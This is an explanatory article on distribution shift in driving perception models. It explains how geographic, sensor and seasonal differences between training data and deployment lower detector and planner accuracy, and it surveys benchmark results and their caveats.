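# Geographic, seasonal and sensor shift between the data and the deployment of driving perception models

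## What is distribution shift in driving perception?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. In automated driving it mainly affects the perception model, the software that turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of the objects around the vehicle. Developers collect training data in a few cities, in certain months, with one set of sensors. The vehicles may then drive in other cities, in other weather or with other sensors, and the model's error rate often rises. The places, seasons and sensors behind the labelled training data are called the source domain, and those in which the model will operate are called the target domain. A developer who wants to move a model from the source domain to the target domain has to know how far performance will fall and what evidence would show that the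 vehicle is still safe.

### What a perception model takes in and puts out

Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, described a typical set-up, used for the Waymo Open Dataset, in which each vehicle carried five cameras and five lidars. A vehicle's sensors, with their positions, orientations and optics, are called its rig. A camera records a grid of colour values, here up to 1920 by 1280 pixels. A lidar sends out laser pulses and records the distance, strength and stretching of each echo. The stretching helps to distinguish dust, fog and rain from solid objects. For every object, the model should output a class (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or sign) and a three-dimensional box with a confidence score. Seven numbers define the box: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. The labels are boxes of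 the same kind, drawn on the recordings by human annotators.

Cameras and lidars have different weaknesses. A camera captures colour and lettering, so a model can read a sign from its images, but a single image contains no distances, and the model has to infer them from apparent size and context. A lidar measures distance directly and emits its own light, but its points are sparse, and how sparse depends on the device. *ST3D* (2021), a method for adapting lidar detectors to new data, lists about 160,000 points per scene for Waymo's data and about 25,000 for nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore with a 32-beam lidar. Neither sensor captures the far side of a car. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a detector must therefore estimate the hidden part of the box from its training examples, which come from the source domain.

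Researchers score a box by intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total volume they cover together. A car 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high fills a box of 10.8 cubic metres. If a detector finds the car but places a box inside the true one that is 15% too short in each dimension, the predicted box fills 6.63 cubic metres and the IoU is 6.63 / 10.8 = 0.85³ = 0.61. The usual threshold for cars is 0.7, so this correct detection counts as both a missed car and a false alarm. When the boxes are compared from above, ignoring height, the IoU is 0.85² = 0.72 and the same box passes.

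Average precision (AP) summarises many such verdicts. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of true objects that it finds. If p(r) is the precision at recall r, then

AP = 100 ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr,

and mAP is the mean of AP over classes. Suppose a test set holds two cars, one with a tight, confident box and one with the short box above. At an IoU threshold of 0.5 both count and AP is 100. At 0.7 recall never passes one half, and AP is 50. Real detectors show the same sensitivity. In *ST3D*'s experiments a detector trained on Waymo's American data scored 27.5 on KITTI, a dataset from Karlsruhe in Germany, at the 0.7 threshold, and 89.9 at 0.5. It found most of the cars and drew poor boxes around them. A reported "drop" is hard to interpret without its threshold.

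### Three kinds of shift

The source domain is a joint distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y, and the target domain is another, Q(x, y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) treats the sensor as a function that maps a scene in the world to an observation. A new city or season changes which scenes occur, while a new sensor rig changes the function, so the same street yields a different x.

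A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y),

and the kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

Covariate shift means that P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y | x) = Q(y | x). For example, a model trained on summer recordings receives images of snow-covered streets in January. The parked cars look different, but their correct label is still "car".

Label shift means that P(y) ≠ Q(y) while P(x | y) = Q(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates the problem with an example from medicine, where a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. A geographic example is a city that has many more motorcycles than the source city, but where the motorcycles are the same makes and are ridden in the same way.

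In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). Under the strict definition of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, P(x) also stays fixed. A change of camera can cause concept shift. A car's height in the image, in pixels, is the focal length in pixels times the car's true height, divided by its distance. A car 1.5 m high that fills 50 pixels is therefore 30 m away if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, but 60 m away if it is 2,000 pixels. A model that has learned to judge distance with the first camera will place every such car seen by the second at half its real distance. If engineers also give the model the focal length, x now includes it and the case becomes covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learning system, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between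 inputs and labels.

Real cases can be hard to classify using these definitions. In a hypothetical example, a distant two-wheeler could be a bicycle or a motorcycle. The two are equally common in the source city, and half of such shapes are motorcycles. In the target city, motorcycles outnumber bicycles four to one. Under label shift, the same shape now has an 80% chance of being a motorcycle, although neither vehicle looks different, while under covariate shift the chance is still 50%. Unlabelled recordings from the target city reveal only Q(x), and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that data cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses without further assumptions.

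If the source data contain no snowy scenes, P(x) is zero for every snowy image, so P(y | x) is undefined there and cannot be compared with Q(y | x). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in this situation and proposes a replacement. Calling snow a covariate shift therefore relies on a human judgement that a person would still say "car", which the source data cannot confirm.

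Whether an unfamiliar sign counts as a change of appearance or a new class also depends on how the dataset defines its classes. *TSCLIP* (2024), on traffic-sign recognition, merges data from ten countries or regions into shared categories, so stop signs with Turkish or Russian lettering belong to one class. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) puts signs with the same meaning but clearly different looks into separate classes. A foreign stop sign is therefore a change of appearance under the first scheme and may be a new class under the second. The model can fail on it in either case, even if the visual difference is small. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained classifiers on synthetic signs and found that they generalised poorly to pictogram designs absent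 from their training data.

### Why real moves mix all three

Researchers usually study shift by training on one public dataset and testing on another. Wang and colleagues compared five such datasets, which differ in nearly every way.

| Dataset | Place | Rain | Night | Lidar | Object types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | No | No | One 64-beam | 8 |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | No | Yes | Two 32-beam | 17 |
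| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | Yes | Yes | One 32-beam | 23 |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | No | No | One 40- or 64-beam, two 40-beam | 9 |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | Yes | Yes | One 64-beam, four 200-beam | 4 |

Moving from KITTI to nuScenes changes the inputs by adding rain and darkness and making the lidar points sparser. It very probably changes the proportions of road users as well. Concept shift arises because the annotators follow different rules. *ST3D* reports that Lyft's labels omit many objects at the sides of the road. When a Waymo-trained detector correctly finds an unlabelled car there, the detection counts as a false positive, so part of the measured drop in performance is due to missing labels rather than detector errors.

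*GeoNet* (2023) tried to separate the components of geographic shift, using ordinary photographs instead of driving data. A classifier trained on American pictures of places lost 20.1 percentage points of accuracy on Asian ones. It still lost 12.9 points after the researchers evened out the number of images per class, which removes most of the label shift. For pictures of objects, the loss fell from 19.4 to 15.4 points. The remaining loss came from different backgrounds and different designs of the same thing. The split is approximate, since the balancing also discarded about a quarter of the classes, but it shows that label shift is not the whole explanation.

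In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such mixed cases aside as rarer than the pure ones and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Mixed cases do not seem rarer in driving, but their difficulty is a good reason to be cautious about any method whose guarantee assumes that only one factor changes.

### The standard comparison

Experiments on shift report up to three scores, all on test data from the target domain. The source-only model comes straight from the source data. The adapted model has had some further treatment, often with unlabelled target data. The target-trained model learned from labelled target data and serves as the reference for what is attainable; papers often call it the oracle. *ST3D* expresses the benefit of adaptation as the share of the gap that it closes:

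closed gap = (adapted − source-only) / (target-trained − source-only).

For the move from Waymo to KITTI the three scores were 27.5, 61.8 and 73.5 AP, so adaptation closed 74.7% of the gap.

Comparing a source-only model's score on new data with its score on the dataset it was trained on is misleading when one dataset is easier than the other. In results from Wang and colleagues, a detector trained on nuScenes scored 40.7 on nuScenes and 68.2 on Waymo, measured in bird's-eye view on cases of moderate difficulty. The score was 27 points higher on Waymo because its scenes, with their much denser lidar points, are easier. A detector trained on Waymo scored 85.9 there, so the loss due to shift is the 18 points between 68.2 and 85.9.

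The closed gap has weaknesses too, because it depends on how well the target-trained model was trained. *ST3D*'s target-trained reference on KITTI rose from 73.5 to 81.9 with finer spatial resolution and more data augmentation. The same adapted score closes 63% of the gap to the higher figure, although the adapted model might have gained from the same changes. Changing the IoU threshold can even reverse the sign of the closed gap. At a threshold of 0.5, the adapted model scored 89.5, slightly below the source-only model's 89.9.

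### Why a random split hides the shift

The usual way to test a model is to set aside part of the collected data at random. The training and test data then both come from P(x, y), so the test score estimates performance under P rather than Q, however many recordings the test uses.

Driving data make this worse because vehicles pass the same places repeatedly. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined online mapping, which predicts lane dividers, road edges and crossings from live sensor data. The standard splits of nuScenes separate recordings by time, yet about 80% of validation samples and 85% of test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample. *StreamMapNet* (2023) measured the overlap by area and also found 85% for the validation set. When *Localization Is All You Evaluate* divided the same cities so that training and test streets lay apart, the best camera model fell from 72.7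 to 26.2 mAP. With whole districts or cities held out, it averaged 21.4. Models trained on the original split had predicted road edges that no camera could see, which suggests that they were identifying the place and reproducing its map from training.

Mapping is the extreme case because roads, unlike cars, stay in place, and the same paper treats splits by time as fair for object detection. Such splits are fair only for testing within the source domain. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared the traffic scenarios that one version of a driving system met in road tests. A classifier trying to distinguish two weeks in the same region was right 53.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, whereas scenarios from different regions differed far more visibly. Testing on a held-out week therefore shows little about performance in another region.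 The study also cautions that a detectable shift does not necessarily change every performance measure by a similar amount.

### The terms of the safety claim

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system states the conditions under which the developer designed it to work, such as road types, regions, weather and light. Assurances of safety don't apply outside the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two ways a traffic sign can be unfamiliar. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but the model may never have learned it because few images were available. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) adapts the idea of an ODD to datasets and includes the sensor configuration, because the configuration determines which parts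 of the surroundings a vehicle can perceive.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers derive safety requirements for each component, such as a pedestrian detector, and offer test results as evidence that the component meets them. For learned components, much of the argument depends on data. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that the test data embody assumptions about where the system may operate. A case built on recordings from Karlsruhe relies on the assumption that the system will operate on similar streets, even if nobody has written that assumption down.

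The data sufficiency argument is the part of the assurance case that claims the training and test data are adequate for the ODD. Hodge and colleagues ask for four properties: the data should cover the whole ODD, contain nothing from outside it, have no unintended shifts from collection or processing, and have a suitable balance between and within classes. The first two depend on the ODD, so if a developer adds a city with snowy winters to it, the same dataset may no longer be sufficient.

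## How much does performance drop in a new city or country?

Measured losses range from a few points to almost the whole score, depending on the task, the two places compared and the metric. In a widely used 2020 comparison, Wang and colleagues trained two lidar detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, on each of five datasets and tested every detector on all five. They converted the data to one format, cut the largest datasets to 11,000 or 12,000 training scenes, and scored only cars. The table gives PointRCNN's 3D AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for the easiest cars, those in full view within 30 m.

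| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

The test data is the same within each column, so the fair comparison is between scores in the same column. On Waymo's data, the detector trained in Karlsruhe scored 11.9, while the one trained on Waymo's own recordings scored 85.3. On the Karlsruhe data, the Waymo-trained detector scored 13.1, while the one trained in Karlsruhe scored 82.5. Some drops within the United States were much smaller. Lyft recorded in Palo Alto, next to Mountain View, where Waymo recorded part of its data, and detectors trained on one of these two datasets and tested on the other lost 13 and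 21 points. Lyft and Waymo also used different lidars, so the sensor alone is unlikely to explain losses of 70 points.

The performance drop was larger for cars farther from the sensor. On KITTI, the Argoverse-trained detector's bird's-eye-view score was 84% of the KITTI-trained detector's for cars closer than 30 m, 48% for cars between 30 and 50 m, and 38% for cars between 50 and 70 m.

### Cars of the wrong size

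Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI to separate missed cars from poorly drawn boxes. Below about 0.4, the detectors trained on the other datasets did as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they had found the cars, but their boxes did not fit.

Much of the error came from differences in car size. The best-selling vehicle was a pickup truck about 5 m long in the United States and the 4 m Volkswagen Golf in Germany. A detector estimates the hidden side of a car from its training examples, so the Waymo-trained detector drew nearly American-sized boxes around German cars.

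The researchers then gave each detected box the true size of its car, without changing its position or heading. For the detector moved from KITTI to Waymo, this raised AP from 11.9 to 77.1, closing 89% of the gap to a detector trained on Waymo. They concluded that car size was the dominant cause of the drop, but their results support this more strongly for some pairs of datasets than for others. Among detectors moved to KITTI, the correct sizes closed 94% of the gap from Waymo, 73% from nuScenes, 52% from Argoverse and 44% from Lyft. The test may understate the effect somewhat, because a detector that misjudges a car's length tends to misplace its centre too.

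Their remedy, statistical normalization, needs no labelled scenes from the target region. It needs only the average height, width and length of the cars there, which a vehicle registry or sales figures could supply. The procedure changes the source data and then retrains:

1. Subtract the mean car size in the source domain from the mean in the target domain, which gives Δ = (Δh, Δw, Δl).
2. Add Δ to the dimensions of every labelled car in the source scenes.
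3. Cut out the lidar points inside each original box, stretch or shrink them to fit the new box, and paste them back into the scene.
4. Continue training the existing detector on the altered scenes.

Suppose cars in the target region are on average 0.8 m longer than those in the training data. A labelled 4.0 m car is stretched to 4.8 m, and its points spread out by 20% along its length. The detector then learns what the near side of a car of the new size looks like.

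For a detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, correcting for the difference in average car size raised AP from 11.9 to 53.3, closing 56% of the gap to a detector trained on Waymo. Fine-tuning on ten labelled Waymo scenes instead raised AP to 70.9, closing 80% of the gap. The main experiment took average car sizes from the target datasets' own labels, so a developer who relied on sales figures might gain less.

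Adding the difference Δ to the detector's output, without retraining, reached only 16.2. When the boxes were compared only from above, the same adjustment raised the score from 45.2 to 86.1, close to the 90.1 of a detector trained on the target data. The boxes now had roughly the right outline on the ground, so the remaining error must have been in their height or vertical position. Wang and colleagues suspect that the adjustment generally over-corrects, because the detector has already adjusted its boxes a little to the points it receives before the full difference is added.

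### A European city through traffic cameras

A detector that draws 2D boxes on a camera image has less trouble with object size, because an object's outline is usually visible, but its performance can still drop sharply in a new city or country. Track 6 of the 2026 AI City Challenge, a competition on traffic video, gave teams about 13,000 images from traffic cameras in an American city, with about 150,000 labelled objects in ten classes, including pickup trucks and pedestrians. The hidden test set mixed images from that city with images from a European one.

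Milestone Systems, the organiser, reports the per-city figures in *What happens when traffic AI model meets a new city?* (2026). In a reference evaluation, mAP was 0.517 in the American city and 0.294 in the European one, a fall of 43%. It fell by 37% for large objects and by 55% for small ones, such as distant pedestrians and cyclists, from an already very low 0.094 to 0.042.

At the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, performance still fell by 42%, so poorly fitting boxes, the main problem for Wang and colleagues' detectors, cannot explain much of the drop. The detector must have missed objects, raised false alarms or confused classes. Confusion is plausible because the classes include both vans and pickup trucks, but the published scores do not show whether it happened. In *DRAFE*, which describes one of the competing entries, Agbobli (2026) found small objects much harder than large ones but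 could not say which kind of error was responsible.

The 43% drop reflects more than geography. The second city also differed in camera viewpoints, scene layout and environmental conditions, according to Project Hafnia's official description, *AI City Challenge Track 6*. The European images may also simply be harder, since the organiser did not publish a score for a model trained on the target city. Milestone Systems also sells access to traffic video, so it has a commercial interest in finding that one city's data are not enough.

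The competition's ranking does not show whether better methods narrow the gap. The winning team reached an mAP of 0.475 on the mixed test and the tenth team 0.353. *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection* (2026), a paper by one entrant, points out that the organisers released no statistics for the separate cities. The winner may therefore have done better in both cities without narrowing the gap between them. The organisers also prohibited outside training data, so teams could not use the obvious remedy of adding more cities. A team from the Beijing Institute of Technology reported that improvements on the available data did not always carry over to the hidden test, a problem that also faces a developer with labelled data from only one city.

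### Planners moved between Boston and Singapore

Much recent work on new cities tests end-to-end planners. These networks use camera images to plan the vehicle's path over the next few seconds, so a perception failure produces a bad path. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) split nuScenes by city, as *CityGen* (2026) also does for its Singapore-to-Boston benchmark. This left about two hours of training recordings per city. They scored a planner by the average distance between its planned positions and the human driver's actual positions over the next three seconds.

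The Boston-trained planner with a conventional backbone (the part of the network that turns images into features) had an error of 0.60 m in Boston and 5.86 m on recordings from Singapore. The share of its planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. The Singapore-trained planner's error rose much less, from 0.87 m in Singapore to 1.11 m in Boston.

The paper reports these results as ratios of 9.8 and 1.3, dividing each planner's error abroad by its error at home. It is fairer to compare each planner with one trained in the target city. The errors are then 6.7 and 1.9 times as large, so the asymmetry is smaller but still marked.

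Other planners have lost much less accuracy on the same move. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of 1.25 m for VAD and 0.90 m for SparseDrive when they were trained in Boston and run in Singapore, and 1.16 m and 1.01 m in the opposite direction. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that SparseDrive, trained on Boston alone, had an error of 0.61 m there and between 1.06 m and 1.32 m in three Singapore districts.

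The planners have similar errors when trained and tested on both cities together (0.69 m for Naeinian and colleagues' planner, 0.91 m for VAD and 0.65 m for SparseDrive), so differences in scoring cannot explain a gap between about 1 m and 5.86 m. The near-tenfold increase seems specific to one planner, or even to one training run, since Naeinian and colleagues trained each version only once. In Fang and colleagues' results, the increase for SparseDrive is 1.7 to 2.2 times its error in Boston.

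Naeinian and colleagues mainly claim that self-supervised pretraining, in which the backbone first learns from unlabeled images, narrows the gap. Their best example used I-JEPA, which trains a network to predict the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. With wide input images and a backbone left unchanged after pretraining, the Boston-trained planner had an error of 0.79 m in Boston and 0.95 m in Singapore, a ratio of only 1.2. The Singapore error is a real improvement on 5.86 m, but the rest of the evidence is weaker.

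- The same backbone did badly when the planner learned in Singapore, with errors of 2.50 m there and 3.50 m in Boston.
- Square input images reversed the pattern. The error was 4.05 m from Boston to Singapore and 0.64 m from Singapore to Boston. No backbone in the study did well in both directions.
- A ratio near one can mean that a planner is equally bad everywhere. One version with DINOv2, another self-supervised method, had a ratio of 1.03 from Singapore to Boston, with errors of 3.69 m and 3.80 m.
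- Some of the numbers conflict. For the wide-image I-JEPA planner, the main table gives an error within Boston of 0.79 m and the supplement gives 1.38 m.

The backbone may also have learned from unlabelled images of the test city. The researchers pretrained it on nuScenes, which covers both cities, and they don't mention using only the source city's images. If they used the whole dataset, the experiment is closer to unsupervised adaptation than to a move into an unknown city, and the improvement might not carry over to a city for which the developer has no images.

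### Driving on the left, and foreign signs

Naeinian and colleagues suggest that the heavy losses in Singapore are partly due to driving on the left. This is plausible because a planner trained in Boston has only had examples of keeping right. But a move from Singapore to Boston also switches sides, so the switch cannot by itself explain why one direction went so much worse. Yasarla and colleagues' planners also showed no consistent asymmetry.

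A second experiment by Naeinian and colleagues is more informative because it includes three American cities. It used NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a planned path against recorded traffic and scores it from 0 to 100. Colliding or leaving the road lowers the whole score, while progress, safe distances and comfort raise it. The table shows the results with a conventional backbone for TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar.

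| Trained on | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The planner trained in Singapore came last there, behind three planners trained without any examples of left-hand traffic, so the side of the road was not decisive. In Pittsburgh, the planner trained in Las Vegas also beat the local one. The amount of training data seems to have mattered more than where it came from.

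The four-city planner's score in each city is a rough baseline for how hard that city is. The Boston-trained planner reached 71% of that baseline in Pittsburgh and 69% in Singapore, so its relative performance dropped about as much in a city with left-hand traffic as in another American city. The Las Vegas-trained planner reached 73% in Pittsburgh and 76% in Singapore. These results make it hard to treat driving side as the main cause of the drop, but they can't rule out an effect, because the Singapore test set has only 13 scenes and the four-city planner had little training data from Singapore.

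Fang and colleagues' results also varied within Singapore, even though traffic keeps left in every district. Their Boston-trained planner had a collision rate of 0.10% in Queenstown and 0.51% in Holland Village, a fivefold difference that a single score for the whole city would not show.

Most of this evidence does not cover traffic signs. Wang and colleagues scored only cars, and the ten classes in Track 6 were vehicles and people. The Austrian and German pictogram study described earlier used synthetic signs, so it does not measure the loss on real roads. In a safety argument for a new country, a detector's score on cars is not evidence that it can recognize the signs there.

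### Planners in German streets

A new city changes how road users behave as well as how they look. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the change in behavior by giving planners the true positions of all road users, so none of the loss was due to perception. It tested planners trained on nuPlan, a large dataset from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, in 1,182 simulated scenarios reconstructed from drone recordings, about 85% of them from four German cities and the rest from San Francisco. The scores again run from 0 to 100, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

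| Planner | Usual test, cities as in training | Sindelfingen | Munich | San Francisco | All new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 27.2 | 57.0 | 77.8 | 48.1 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.3 | 34.0 |
| PLUTO (imitation plus rules) | 92.9 | 11.9 | 45.6 | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 49.2 | 21.5 | 36.8 | 37.5 |
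| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 73.5 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 72.6 |

The five planners score within ten points of each other on the usual test, but their scores spread over almost forty points in the new places. Scores dropped the most for the planners that learned by imitating human drivers, while CaRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation, kept most of its score. The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, drove too cautiously. It caused a collision in about 11% of scenarios, no more than CaRL, but covered only half the distance the human driver did.

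Canevaro and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance to dense crowds of pedestrians and cyclists, which are rare in the training data. The San Francisco results only partly fit this explanation. PDM-Closed and CaRL did far better there than in Germany, but Diffusion Planner scored higher in Sindelfingen. The new scenarios also include car parks and pedestrian areas, which would be unfamiliar to these planners in any country.

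The scores depend heavily on the rules of the test. Under nuPlan's standard thresholds, even the recorded human drivers would have scored about 65 in the new scenarios, so the researchers relaxed several limits. For example, they cut the minimum time to collision from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds. The scores also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 to 63.0 when the other vehicles could react to the planner.

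The benchmark shows that when an end-to-end planner performs worse in a new city, its vision may not be the only cause, and that even a perfect detector would not make a familiar planner safe in Munich.

### Has more data closed the gap?

Training on more places helps when the target is among them. In the NAVSIM results, the planner trained on all four cities scored 75.7 in Pittsburgh, against 52.9 for the planner trained on Pittsburgh alone. Both planners had trained on Pittsburgh, so these scores don't measure how well a planner would do in a fifth city.

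*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) addresses the question directly, but its experiment does not establish the claim in its title. Jaiswal trained networks to predict how traffic will develop, using the positions and speeds of road users rather than images, and measured their prediction error, or "surprise", on recordings from Miami and Austin. The average surprise was 0.273 after training on 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan, and 0.228 after training on the same number drawn from both nuPlan and a Miami and Austin dataset. The more diverse training set included the test cities, which is an advantage separate from diversity. A network trained on 200,000 scenarios from Miami and Austin alone scored 0.264, but that result came from a single run that became unstable. Surprise is also calculated from each network's own internal features, so a lower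 number does not necessarily mean a better prediction.

Another way to use scale is to train planners to match the image features of a large vision model pretrained on general images. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, did this with three planners, then ran them without further training in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real recordings. Their overall scores rose by 2.7, 6.4 and 3.0 points, but the best still reached only 28.6 out of 100. Using an untrained vision model instead lowered scores on the planners' original benchmark, so the benefit came from what the large model had learned. The planners were tested in a new simulator rather than a chosen new city, so the results do not show how much of a geographic gap such models would close.

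The nuPlan planners give better evidence on whether broader training data helps, because they were trained on data from four cities on two continents and tested in German cities absent from that data. Most still lost more than half their score. Four cities are few compared with the coverage of a commercial fleet that records in many countries, and none of these experiments had access to such fleet data. Whether training on it would prevent large drops in new cities remains an open question.

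## How much do season, climate and weather change performance?

Driving conditions also change for a vehicle that never leaves its city. Weather is the state of the air and the road at a given moment, such as rain, fog or falling snow. A season changes the scene for weeks, whatever the weather: trees lose their leaves, snow hides the lane markings, the sun stays low, the days are short and people wear thick coats. Climate is how often each of these conditions occurs in a region. A recording team can wait a few days for rain, but it has to wait months for winter, and in some places it will never get snow. In *MSU-4S*, Kent, Alyaqoub and colleagues (2024) attribute the lack of winter weather in Waymo's public dataset to where it was recorded, in Phoenix and the San Francisco area.

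Much of this is covariate shift, but the mix of road users changes too. Kent and colleagues ran a detector over more than 100,000 frames from Michigan and counted about 15 cyclists per 1,000 vehicles in clear weather and 7 in snow. The detector may also have missed more cyclists in snow.

### What weather does to the sensors

A lidar pulse that hits a snowflake produces a false point in mid-air. The flake also hides part of what is behind it and weakens the light that continues past it. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) examined winter scans from Michigan and found that falling snow made up 9% of the lidar points on average and 28% in the worst scan. Spray from other vehicles has a similar effect.

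Fog weakens a lidar pulse continuously as it travels. If α is the attenuation per metre, the echo from an object at distance R falls to e^(−2αR) of its strength in clear air. The factor of 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back. By a common rule of thumb, α is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. At a visibility of 100 m, a car 50 m away returns e⁻³, or 5%, of its usual echo. Light from the car to a camera crosses the fog only once, so the car's contrast falls to e^(−1.5), or 22%, of its clear-air value.

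Fog droplets also reflect light, and the lidar's software may keep their echo and drop the car's. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset that stores the full returning signal, shows that ordinary peak detection discards most object returns in dense fog. A perception model that receives only the remaining points cannot recover the lost ones, whatever its training. The dataset's real recordings so far come from artificial fog, so the result still needs confirming in natural fog.

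A dry road scatters a laser pulse in all directions, and some of the light returns to the sensor. A film of water reflects most of the pulse forward, so the lidar records no road surface there. The pulse can also bounce off the wet road onto another object and back, which produces a mirror image of that object below the ground. Kent and colleagues show both effects in their recordings.

Cameras lose contrast in fog and at night, and a low sun shining into the lens can wash out part of the image. Water drops, snow or dirt on the lens can block the view completely. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a dataset recorded in varied weather, by how much of the camera image remained usable. Snow, rain or fog blocked the whole image in 9 sequences and part of it in another 28.

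### One route through four seasons

Kent and colleagues kept the place and the sensors fixed by repeatedly driving the same vehicle around an 11.2 km loop in Michigan. They trained a lidar detector separately on clear, rainy and snowy recordings and tested each version in all three conditions. The table gives the AP for vehicles at an IoU threshold of 0.7 where the training and test weather match, and the change in AP where they differ.

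| Trained in | Tested in clear weather | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 54.2 | −10.7 | −18.5 |
| Rain | −3.9 | 50.6 | −5.2 |
| Snow | −3.2 | −0.9 | 54.2 |

The detector trained in clear weather lost about a third of its score in snow. At the looser threshold of 0.5, it still lost 12.5 of its 68 points, so poorly fitting boxes explain only part of the loss. Snow itself did not seem to make the task harder, since the detector trained in snow scored as well in snow as the other did in clear weather. The snow-trained detector also lost only 3 points in clear weather. On this route, a developer limited to lidar recordings from one kind of weather would have done better with snow.

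A camera detector trained on clear summer images scored 40.3 mAP in summer. It lost 13.4 points in winter snow, 5.6 in spring rain and 9.2 in autumn, although the autumn weather was clear too. The change of season alone therefore seems to have lowered the score more than rain did, and a test plan organised only by weather would miss this effect. However, the study reports no comparison between two summer drives, so part of the autumn loss could come from ordinary differences between recording days. A detector trained on winter images also lost accuracy in other seasons, dropping 15.3 points in summer and 19.3 in autumn.

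Settled snow also hides the markings and textures that some tasks depend on. In *SnowyLane* (2025), two lane detectors trained on 10,000 summer frames fell to a 2D image accuracy of about 0.05 under heavy snow cover. Under light snow, they still found the lanes in the image, but their 3D accuracy dropped by about 90%. Another method used lidar to find the roadside marker posts, which still stood above the snow, and inferred the lane from them. It reached a 3D accuracy of up to 0.74.

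Finding the vehicle's own position becomes harder for similar reasons. *One year in a forest* (2026) compared camera images that an off-road robot took on the same forest routes in August and January. Undisturbed snow left the lower part of the winter images almost featureless. A program that tracks the robot's movement from the images picked out 25 reference frames in ten seconds of summer video but only one in winter.

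### How much of the loss is due to falling snow?

*How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) compares snowy and clear weather within the same winter. It pairs the 74 snowy sequences in the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC), from around Waterloo, Ontario, with clear recordings that the same vehicle made in the same period, mostly on the same roads. For 21 sequences without a close match, it uses clear recordings from a similar setting.

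A detector trained on the clear recordings scored 73.5 AP for cars in clear weather and 64.2 in snow. One trained on the snowy recordings scored 67.4 in snow, recovering 3.2 of the 9.3 points lost. The remaining gap of 6.1 points suggests that the snow had removed information that no training could restore.

The shift itself was therefore much smaller than the 18 points in Michigan. Different detectors and scoring rules may explain part of the difference. Each Canadian pair also came from a single season, whereas Kent and colleagues' clear-weather lidar recordings may have been made outside winter.

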